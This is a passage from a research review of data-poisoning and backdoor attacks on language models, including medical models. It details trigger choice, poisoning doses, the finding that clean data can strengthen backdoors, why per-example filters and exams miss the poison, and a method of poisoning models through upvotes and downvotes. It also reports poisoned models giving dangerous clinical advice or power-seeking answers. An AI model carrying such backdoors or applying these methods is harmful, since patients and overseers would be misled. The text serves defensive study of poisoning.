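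Every poisoned number list came with both a number task and the trigger name. Associating German with number tasks would not lead a student to use it in a short story. Psychologists have long described a similar effect in animals. If a light and a tone always appear together before food, a strong association with the light limits what the animal learns about the tone, and showing the light without food can reverse this.

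Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a regression with two features, the task and the trigger. Let *θ* be the full strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let *b*_task and *b*_trig be the parts that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training minimizes

*n*_p(*θ* − *b*_task − *b*_trig)² + *q* · *n*_c · *b*_task² + *a* · *b*_task² + *c* · *b*_trig²

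Here *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c is the number of clean ones. *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* are penalties that keep the student close to the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* extra examples with only the task and *c* extra examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

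Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task takes up most of the prompt and the whole reply, while the trigger is a single name, so connecting the trait with the task requires a smaller change to the student than connecting it with the trigger.

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives (*a* + *q* · *n*_c) · *b*_task = *c* · *b*_trig = *n*_p(*θ* − *b*_task − *b*_trig). Solving for *L* = *b*_trig/*θ*, the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, gives

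*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*_c))

With *n*_p = 5,000, *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500, *q* = 1 and no clean data, *c*/*n*_p is 0.3 and *c*/*a* is 30, so *L* = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The student attributes about 96% of the trait to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 1/1.315, or about 0.76. The first 5,000 clean examples produce most of that increase, bringing *L* to about 0.63. No amount of clean data can raise *L* above 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77.

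The 0.76 is close to the measured 72% only by coincidence, since Clarke and colleagues chose *a* and *c* for illustration and *L* is not a percentage of German answers. The position of the peak is a better test because it doesn't depend on those choices as long as *a* is small. For a training set of fixed size and *q* = 1, *L* is highest when half the examples are poisoned. The measured peaks at 30% and 35% would require a *q* of about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean and poisoned prompts looked almost the same.

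The logistic model of the symptom checker did not show this effect because it started with a checker that had already learned from clean conversations to give good advice. Its *b*, the tendency to give bad advice without the phrase, stayed fixed while the poison raised *w*, the weight of the phrase. Without clean conversations to keep *b* low, the poison would have raised both.

Clarke and colleagues found some support for their explanation in the numbers that each student computes while reading a prompt. They measured how far these had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted by 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for the others. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones shifted by 600 for the trigger name and close to zero for the others. The German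 instruction itself shifts the original model by 736. The comparison covers only two students, but it fits the idea that training on poisoned lists alone teaches a weak general tendency, while training on a mixture teaches a strong one that depends on the trigger.

### When the effect disappears

Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger by taking the names out of all prompts in nine versions of the number experiment, including some that had produced more than 90% German answers. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine. Without a name, clean and poisoned lists answer the same kind of prompt in different ways, and the student cannot tell them apart.

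The effect also vanished when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with unrelated general instructions and answers. When they replaced only half, some of the effect remained. The rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the general answers.

In the bird experiment, the modern names of the same species strengthened the poison most, and general instructions had no effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, some less closely matched data also strengthened it. Poison alone produced 6.7% misaligned answers. Adding closely matched clean data raised this to 15.7%, general instructions to 9.7% and coding instructions to 8.8%, while adding mathematics problems gave 6.0%. An attacker may therefore get some help from ordinary data, but needs clean examples of the same task for the strongest effect.

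The poison had no effect when there were too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers from Qwen3-8B, 500 produced 18%, and 1,500 produced 70%. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged over before each weight update. Clarke and colleagues used batches of 128, so 500 poisoned lists averaged less than one per batch. Smaller batches produced 0% German answers in every run.

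Near this minimum, more clean data weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they fell to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the student learned the backdoor even when there were 400,000 clean ones. The regression has no batches, so it cannot reproduce the decline seen with 500 poisoned lists.

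The optimizer is the rule that turns derivatives into changes of the weights. Most language-model training uses AdamW or something similar, which adapts the size of each weight's change to that weight's recent derivatives. Plain gradient descent makes every change proportional to the current derivative. In one version of the experiment, Gemma gave 88% to 98% German answers with AdamW and none with plain gradient descent at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced a weak 19th-century persona that was as common without the trigger as with it. The runs with plain gradient descent may simply have trained too little, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge.

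### How far the result reaches

Clarke and colleagues tested only two language models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, on data they had constructed for the experiment. In all but one comparison they trained the models with LoRA, the small add-on that made poisoning much easier for Sun and colleagues. In the remaining comparison they updated every weight of Gemma. All nine students learned to answer the trigger name in German, but six stopped as training continued. The learning rates differed, so it is unclear whether the backdoor is less stable without LoRA.

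Clean data was also not always necessary. Gemma began to learn the German backdoor from poison alone at about 50,000 examples and gave 100% German answers at 200,000. The regression fails to predict this because, without clean data, it gives an *L* near zero however large *n*_p becomes. It also fails for a teacher that Clarke and colleagues had trained to give power-seeking answers to users with the trigger name. According to the regression, more poisoned and clean data should have strengthened the backdoor. But the student gave misaligned answers to the trigger name 70% of the time after training on about 4,700 of this teacher's poisoned lists and 95,000 clean ones, and only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each.

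If the poisoned answers openly show the bad behaviour, a model may learn it without clean data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, and the model gave misaligned answers to more than half of the unrelated test questions. Putting a trigger on these examples and adding 30,000 ordinary instructions hid the misalignment, which disappeared on prompts without the trigger but stayed at around 40% with it.

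Dubiński and colleagues had already found the same pattern in larger commercial models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with harmless chats. Overall misalignment on code-like prompts rose with the share of insecure code, but for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

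*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives another case in which more poison can weaken a backdoor. In a linear model, a larger share of poisoned data increases the weight on a faint trigger but can reduce the weight on a strong one. This mechanism differs from the one Clarke and colleagues propose.

### Why other experiments found no such increase

Clean data can simultaneously contradict the poison, separate the trigger from the task, and spread the poisoned examples more thinly over the training steps. Which effect dominates depends on what the training set already contains.

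The amount of clean data hardly mattered in the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues. Their training data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, which gave the model a contrast with the poisoned answers from the start. The extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions, which could do little to sharpen that contrast. Similarly, in the worked example above, *L* rises only from 0.69 to 0.76 when the clean data grows from 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned answers in the Llama experiment also showed the harmful behaviour openly, which number lists do not. Souly and colleagues never trained Llama on the poisoned examples alone, so it isn't known whether the refusals were necessary.

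Clean data weakens a trait most clearly when no trigger distinguishes the clean examples from the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the trait almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. The clean and poisoned examples in that experiment push the same weights in opposite directions, as they do in the symptom checker's headache conversations.

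Clarke and colleagues also cite *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) as evidence that clean data can weaken poison. Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the human preference data for a backdoor to survive the training of both the reward model and the language model. But they varied the share by altering more or fewer examples in a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples, about 2,100 at 5%, changed along with the share. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a larger clean dataset would have protected the model.

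Clean examples that contain the trigger, however, can weaken a backdoor because they contradict it directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports a case of this with inoculation prompts. When the researchers mistakenly labelled good examples as bad and gave them the inoculation prompt, the unwanted behaviour under that prompt could become weaker. A company could use the same method against a backdoor, but only if it knew or guessed the trigger.

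### Judging a batch of user data by itself

Suppose the company behind the symptom checker receives 5,000 conversations from a new supplier. A cautious engineer fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, asks it a few hundred medical questions, and finds nothing wrong. The number-list experiment shows that this test can miss the poison entirely. A model fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone showed the backdoor behavior 0% of the time, even on prompts with the trigger, but the same lists produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed them with clean data of the same kind. The company's existing conversations would be clean data of the same kind as the supplier's.

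Reading the conversations one at a time might not help either, because the number lists contain no German and the old bird names are historically accurate. Any filter that judges each example separately is limited, since the same example can be harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

A more reliable test is to compare two models, one trained on all the data the company plans to use and one trained on the same data without the new batch. This takes two training runs for one supplier, or 21 runs to test each of 20 suppliers separately. The test questions have to contain the trigger, which the company doesn't know. The company could start with names, greetings and formats that are common in the new batch and rare elsewhere. An inexact guess may be enough to raise suspicion. In the reward-hacking experiment, an instruction that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention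 gaming the task still produced 9.5% misaligned answers, compared with 5.0% from the untrained model.

Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing or standardising the features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. The model would then have fewer ways to distinguish the new conversations from the clean data, so the clean data would be more likely to counteract them. Removing these features would also help when there is no attacker. If one supplier's conversations all began with the same greeting and happened to contain poor advice, the greeting could become a trigger by accident. But an attacker can choose a trigger that the company has no reason to remove, such as a common first name or a symptom.

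## Clinical models trained to give wrong advice

Bad medical advice can be harder to recognise than a reply in the wrong language, because the model can give plausible reasons for it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned eight models to discourage vaccination, prescribe a dangerous pair of drugs or order unnecessary scans. Their attack used no trigger and needed a much larger share of poisoned training data than the backdoors in the earlier experiments.

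### Three clinical tasks and a thousand hospital notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Yang and colleagues selected 1,200 discharge notes and had GPT-4 summarise them, which cut the average length from 4,042 tokens to 696. They used 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

For every note, GPT-4 answered three questions: whether the patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, what the diagnosis was and which drug to give, and which tests the patient needed. It answered each question once normally and once with an extra instruction that made the answer harmful. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or added a fixed list of scans regardless of the patient's condition.

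The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on either the 1,000 clean or the 1,000 poisoned answers to one of the questions. They left the harmful instruction out of the training data, so each poisoned example paired an ordinary question with a harmful answer. They trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service and used a memory-saving form of LoRA for six open models, including the specialist medical model PMC-Llama.

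The table gives the share of test notes for which each model made the recommendation, first after clean fine-tuning and then after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
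| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 22.4% → 81.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5% → 2.0% | 0.5% → 80.1% | 19.4% → 85.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.5% → 1.5% | 0.5% → 85.1% | 19.9% → 79.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

With only 200 test notes, each percentage is uncertain by several points, but the changes are far larger than that. Newer models were not consistently safer. After poisoning, Llama-3.3 70B recommended the vaccine more often than Llama-2 70B, but it also prescribed the dangerous drugs more often.

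The poisoned models gave reasons for their advice. Yang and colleagues found harmful recommendations such as ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so they had not just learned the style of one hospital's notes.

For most of the models, adding the harmful instruction to the prompt had about the same effect as poisoned fine-tuning. The exception was PMC-Llama, which followed instructions poorly. It prescribed the drug pair for only 11.4% of patients when the instruction was in the prompt, but for 74.1% after poisoned fine-tuning.

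These effects are large partly because fine-tuning easily changes a model's standard answer to a fixed question. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8.0% of the patients. Fine-tuning on a thousand clean answers raised this to 86.6%, a change about as large as the drop that poisoning caused. The test questions also had the same wording as the training questions. A model that has learned to argue against a vaccine in response to a hospital's standard question may answer differently when patients ask about it in their own words, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

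### Exam scores after poisoning

A hospital that wants to check a model might give it a medical exam. Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using three common medical question sets, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They compared each poisoned model with the clean model for the same task, which gave nine pairs of scores. Eight of the pairs differed by less than 4 percentage points, and in three of those the poisoned model did better. The largest difference was on PubMedQA, where the poisoned drug-prescribing model scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for the clean one.

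Yang and colleagues describe the scores as similar, but chance probably doesn't explain all the differences. The 6.5-point fall is about three times its standard error. After training against the vaccine, the MedMCQA score was 69.9%, compared with 73.6% for the clean model, and that fall is nearly four times its standard error. Someone who also had the clean model could have noticed that the poisoned ones were slightly worse. A hospital that receives only the poisoned model can't make that comparison, and a score of 69.9% would not look suspicious by itself. The exams also don't test the behavior that the attacker changed.

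### Why the attack needed so much poison

The results in the table come from training sets in which every answer was poisoned. Yang and colleagues also mixed clean and poisoned answers in different proportions. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share grew, levelling off at around 75% for CT scans and X-rays but continuing to increase beyond that for vaccines and ultrasounds. Small poisoned shares affected the GPT models less than the Llama-2 models, and Llama models of different sizes showed similar trends.

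Some of the levelling off may have occurred because there was little room left for an increase. GPT-4o recommended CT scans for 75.0% of patients after clean training and 92.0% after fully poisoned training. If a model trained on a mixture gives harmful answers in proportion to their share of the data, the expected rate at 75% poison is 0.25 × 75.0 + 0.75 × 92.0, or about 88%, only 4 points below the fully poisoned model. For vaccines, the same calculation gives about 40%, still 20 points above the fully poisoned model's 20.4%.

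Yang and colleagues attribute the high dose to the complexity of the tasks, since their models had to write a convincing medical argument rather than a label or fixed phrase. The lack of a trigger probably matters more. The clean and poisoned examples asked the same question about the same kind of patient, so every clean answer counteracted the poisoned ones, as in the symptom checker's headache conversations. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, only the poisoned examples contained the trigger, and 100 of them worked even among 100,000 examples.

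The study does not show which explanation is right. Yang and colleagues did not repeat their tasks with a trigger, which would have kept the complexity the same while removing the conflict between clean and poisoned answers. They also kept the training set at 1,000 examples, so the number of poisoned answers rose along with their share. If the explanation based on the missing trigger is right, adding 750 poisoned answers to 100,000 clean ones for the same question would have had almost no effect.

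The proportion of false data matters a great deal to an attacker who can only contribute data. If the symptom checker's company has 1,900 honest conversations about sudden, severe headaches, an attacker needs to add 5,700 false ones to reach 75%. The company would probably notice if most of its headache conversations advised people to stay at home, though a smaller share would still harm some patients.

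### An attacker who trains the model

Yang and colleagues consider a different attacker, one who fine-tunes a model and distributes the altered weights. A hospital might then build the model into its own software. This attacker chooses all the training data and can poison 100% of it, so the dose curve does not limit the attack. The study shows what a malicious supplier could do to a medical model, but it does not test whether patients or doctors could do the same by using one.

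*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attacker with even more control, who plants false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without any poisoned training examples. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed the same.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tried both editing the model directly and poisoning its training data. They used BioGPT, an open model trained on biomedical literature, and fine-tuned one version on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. For the poisoning attack, they had GPT-3.5 answer treatment questions fluently but include an unsuitable drug or procedure.

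One of the resulting models generated the claim that doctors commonly prescribe mesna for diarrhoea. The correct answer was loperamide; mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy. The inserted terms appeared much more often in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models'. But Das and colleagues measured success by counting those terms, and an answer can mention a drug without recommending it. The study is an early demonstration that poisoned data can corrupt treatment advice, but it provides little evidence about how many poisoned examples an attacker would need.

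### False diagnoses and false reassurance

*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a defence, contains the experiments closest to an attack on a symptom checker. It introduces three attacks in which the trigger is a word or topic that belongs naturally in the conversation. Poisoned examples made up 5% to 10% of the training data.

One attack targeted models that sort descriptions of symptoms into 22 medical conditions. The attacker used a common symptom as the trigger and wanted the model to respond to it by diagnosing high blood pressure. A company that sells blood pressure drugs might have this goal. Two of the three small classifiers gave the false diagnosis in about 95% of tests that included the trigger, and the third did so in 69%.

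Another attack targeted classifiers that sorted texts by mental health problem. The trigger was the name of an invented social media app. When the name appeared, the classifiers labelled people with signs of social media addiction as psychologically healthy in 95% to 100% of tests.

Afane and colleagues tested their referral attack on seven small chat models, using a dataset of about 10,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. When a patient mentioned an eyesight problem, the poisoned model recommended a particular provider and gave a link to book an appointment. The attack succeeded 31% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Such a referral might not harm the patient, but it could earn the attacker money, and a safety test for dangerous advice would probably miss it.

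These success rates are uncertain. The referral attack averaged about 76% over the seven models in the main results, but it peaked at only 46% in a separate comparison of different shares of poisoned data, and Afane and colleagues do not explain why the two figures differ. The diagnosis attack peaked at 82% in the same comparison. They also report that updating every weight made the attacks stronger than using LoRA did, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found.

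Even with the lower figures, the attacks worked with a much smaller share of poisoned data than the 75% at which some of Yang and colleagues' results levelled off. This fits the idea that the amount of poisoned data needed depends more on the trigger than on the medical subject. The comparison is loose, because the largest model in the SCOUT experiments had about a billion parameters and a classifier only has to choose a label.

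A symptom is a convenient trigger because patients will mention it themselves. But symptoms also appear in unpoisoned training examples, along with the right diagnosis, so a backdoor triggered by a common symptom would be harder to plant than one triggered by a rare symptom.

Attackers can also target predictions of whether a patient will survive. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, planted a backdoor in a model that makes these predictions from hospital records, using the pattern of missing entries as the trigger. Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted backdoors in four small language models that predict survival from intensive care notes, using 14,068 hospital visits for training. The models gave the attacker's prediction for 88% to 91% of notes with the trigger, and still ranked ordinary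 patients by risk about as well as before.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could delay urgent treatment by using a backdoor to make a model predict that a dying patient will survive. This attack succeeded in 90% of their tests. But 88% of the patients in the test data survived, so even a clean model might wrongly predict survival for many of those who died. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is due to the backdoor. The reverse attack, which made the model predict death for patients who survived, also succeeded 90% of the time. This result is more convincing because a clean model would rarely make that mistake.

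The attacker in this experiment also controls the training. Besides poisoning the data, Lyu and colleagues changed the training objective so that some parts of the model concentrated on the trigger. A person who only contributes records could not change the objective.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

The smallest share of poisoned data in medical research comes from an experiment on pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

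According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the 0.001% was one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 false articles, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

The gap between 0.001% and 75% is smaller than it looks because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues' 75% is a share of the answers to a single question, while Alber and colleagues' 0.001% is a share of a collection that is mostly about other subjects. The false articles made up a much larger share of the text on the subjects they covered. The 4.8% increase in harmful content that Alber and colleagues found is also small compared with the fall in vaccine recommendations from 99.5% to 20.4% that Yang and colleagues found.

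TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate keeps the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%, which is a reasonable assumption for an attack without a trigger.

Unlike Yang and colleagues' attacker, this attacker needs no access to the model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where research team member Eric Oermann works, describes how someone could publish false pages shortly before a known web crawl and hide the text from human visitors. NYU Langone also says that the team injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the experiment simulated the attack on The Pile. It didn't test whether an AI company's crawler would collect the pages or whether its filters would remove them. False medical documents can also mislead a system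 that looks them up while answering, as in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), but this doesn't change the model's weights.

Alber and colleagues' result does not directly apply to fine-tuning on user data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and the model already has medical knowledge when fine-tuning begins. A poisoning rate of 0.001% would amount to less than half a conversation among the symptom checker's 40,000.

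### Insiders and staged patients

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) considers how people inside the health system could poison its models. The paper reviews 41 studies and constructs eight attack scenarios, which it describes as projections rather than documented incidents. Two of the scenarios involve data that clinicians and patients produce during ordinary care.

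In the first scenario, an employee can access the feedback that a hospital uses to adapt a language model to its needs. The employee adds 100 to 200 biased examples to a set of 1,000 to 5,000, and the model learns to recommend certain drugs when a patient's case contains a subtle cue. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in this scenario, meaning that studies in related fields support it.

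The scenario is plausible because the training set is small and the employee can influence the preferred answers directly. The paper's success rates have weaker support. For clinical decision support, it lists rates of 60% to 75% with 100 to 250 poisoned examples and cites the experiments by Rando and Tramèr. Those experiments did not involve medicine, and the backdoor needed about 2,100 mislabelled examples to survive both stages of training. For its figures on clinical documentation and diagnosis, the paper cites Wan and colleagues, who tested tasks such as judging the tone of a review.

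In the second, more elaborate scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to make appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. Each recruit describes scripted symptoms, such as unusual heart complaints that they play down as stress, and uses certain phrases. Note-taking software records the visit for the doctor, and the health system later trains its diagnostic models on the records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent.

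The staged patients would control what they say, but not the doctor's diagnosis or the test results. If they are healthy, a reassuring diagnosis would be correct, so their records would be clean-label poison. Wan and colleagues showed that such poison can work, though less well than false labels. But the records would also contain normal test results, and a model could learn to rely on those instead of the phrases. It would then still recognise a real heart patient whose results were abnormal. An experiment with synthetic records could test this without sending anyone to a clinic.

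Abtahi and colleagues argue that to discover staged visits, a hospital would have to look for patterns across many patients' records. Privacy laws in the United States and Europe allow this under certain conditions, but hospitals often avoid it because of the legal risk. The paper's estimates of how long an attack would stay hidden range from three months to several years and rest on expert judgement.

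The paper also overgeneralizes in concluding that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI regardless of dataset size. The evidence that the number needed stays nearly constant comes mainly from backdoor attacks, while Yang and colleagues' attack, which used no trigger, became steadily stronger as poisoned samples replaced more of the clean data.

### The untested route through users

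General searches of PubMed and preprint archives turn up no study in which patients' or clinicians' own inputs poisoned a medical language model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an incident might appear only in news reports or a hospital's internal files. An incident could also be hard to recognise, because medical models make mistakes without any attacker, and a hospital would have to trace the bad advice to particular training examples to show that someone had planted it.

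The existing experiments leave out most of what would happen to a patient's conversation before a model was trained on it. A patient who wants to plant a false answer has to get it into the data through a prompt, a rating or an imported conversation, and the company may then discard or correct it.

A realistic test could start with a large set of clean medical conversations and a model that already gives sound advice. Researchers would add false conversations about one set of symptoms, with and without a trigger, and vary the clean and poisoned data separately. They would write only the parts that a user controls, and select and review the data as a company does. They would then compare the model's advice on those symptoms with the advice of a model trained only on the clean conversations.

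## Poisoning through upvotes and downvotes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who can only write prompts and rate answers can plant false statements in a model. Their attacker has an ordinary account and no access to the weights, training data or other people's chats. The provider later fine-tunes the model on the attacker's ratings and everyone else's.

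The attacker first has to get the model to write the false statement. The model would normally answer a plain question correctly or say that it doesn't know, so the attacker instead gives it two statements, one false and one ordinary, and asks it to pick one at random. When the model picks the false one, the attacker upvotes the response. In a second version, the prompt also ends with the plain question whose answer the attacker hopes to corrupt.

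Models follow such an instruction often enough for the attack to work. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it.

In the training experiments, Hillel and colleagues constructed the records that such an attacker would leave behind instead of collecting real votes. They prepared the false and ordinary statements in advance, then marked the false ones as liked and the ordinary ones as disliked. These records were tidier than records made from Zephyr's own answers would have been.

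### Why an answer given half the time is the best one to reward

Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single answers marked as good or bad. It suits the data that a thumbs button produces. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a rating *f*, which is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, training reduces

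KTO loss = 1 − σ(*fβ*[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀])

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) is the logistic function, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is log(*π_θ*(*y* | *x*)/*π*_ref(*y* | *x*)), where *π_θ* is the model in training and *π*_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The value of *r* is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers that the model in training would give. The constant *β*, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how quickly the loss levels off as *r* moves away from *z*₀.

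Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*. A provider can collect such pairs by showing users two answers side by side. Training reduces

DPO loss = −log σ(*β*[*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)])

Hillel and colleagues say that their prompts work well because *r* is near zero for them, and the losses change the model most when *r* is near zero. That can't be the whole reason, because the model starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so *r* is initially zero for every answer to every prompt. Jian and Yang (2026) make this point in their analysis of DPO in *DPOison-VL*.

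The advantage of even odds comes from elsewhere. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability *q* and the ordinary one with probability 1 − *q*. Write *q* = σ(*s*), so that a higher score *s* makes the false answer more likely. A small increase in *s* raises log *q* by 1 − *q* times that increase, and lowers log(1 − *q*) by *q* times it. The slope of the KTO loss with respect to *r* is *β*/4 in size at the start. A thumbs up for the false answer therefore pushes *s* up by an amount proportional to (*β*/4)(1 − *q*), and a thumbs down for the ordinary answer pushes it up by an amount proportional to (*β*/4)*q*. Since the attacker doesn't know which answer will come, the average push per prompt is

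*q* · (*β*/4)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*) · (*β*/4)*q* = (*β*/2) · *q*(1 − *q*)

This is largest at *q* = 1/2 and about 25 times smaller at 1% or 99%. If the model almost never gives the false answer, the attacker has almost nothing to reward. If it almost always does, for instance because the prompt contains an instruction to repeat a sentence, the reward changes little.

With DPO, a pair pushes *s* by an amount proportional to *β*/2 regardless of *q*, because log *q* − log(1 − *q*) equals *s*. But the attacker needs one answer of each kind to form a pair, and the chance that two answers differ is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is again highest when *q* is one half.

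An attacker gets the most effect per attempt when the desired answer has a 50% chance of appearing. An upvote for an answer with a 10% chance pushes the model 1.8 times as hard, but the attacker needs five times as many attempts, on average, to get that answer. An attacker who can request unlimited new answers might accept the lower odds.

The calculation applies only to the attack prompt, but the attacker wants the false answer to appear when somebody else asks an ordinary question. Whether the change carries over to such questions has to be tested experimentally.

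### What 200 poisoned ratings did to Zephyr

Hillel and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on sets of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The attacks concerned an invented African animal, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, so an eavesdropper can intercept the connection.

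In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a poisoned and a normal option, so a model with no preference would pick the poisoned one half the time. In the open-ended tests, the model wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer contained or reflected the poison.

| Planted behaviour and method | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|
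| Invented animal, KTO, random choice only | 5% | 51% | little or no effect |
| Invented animal, KTO, question added | 5% | 65% | little or no effect |
| False financial news, KTO | 34% | 80.7% | little or no effect |
| Insecure code, KTO | not given | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but it brought Zephyr only to chance level. Adding the plain question to the attack prompt made Zephyr favour the false statement, which fits the idea that the attack works better when the poisoned conversations resemble the later ones. For the financial news, the unpoisoned model already chose the false option about a third of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to make things up when a question is ambiguous.

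A provider's routine tests would probably not have detected the poisoning. On a short version of a common general-knowledge exam, the models poisoned with the invented animal scored around 60%, close to their score before the poisoning.

The insecure code is the most worrying result, because it appeared in free-form answers after only 200 poisoned examples. This case is also the closest to how companies already train coding assistants on what programmers accept and reject. But the size of the effect is unknown without a measure of how often the unpoisoned model writes insecure code. Programmers often switch off certificate checks in example code, and Zephyr may have learned to do this before the attack.

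Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback in the false-news experiment. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, Zephyr still chose the false option 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues similarly found that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples.

### Free answers were much harder to change

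For the invented animal and the financial news, the attack had almost no effect once the model could answer in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of the examples poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, Zephyr went back to its ordinary answers. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

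A model can favor a false statement in a two-option test and still rarely produce it in a free answer. Suppose that after training, the model gives one particular true sentence with a probability of 0.05% and the false one with a probability of 0.1%. It would choose the false sentence in a multiple-choice test because that sentence is twice as likely as the true one. But someone who asks the plain question would see the false sentence only once in a thousand answers. An attacker who wants to mislead the public needs to change the free answers, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements.

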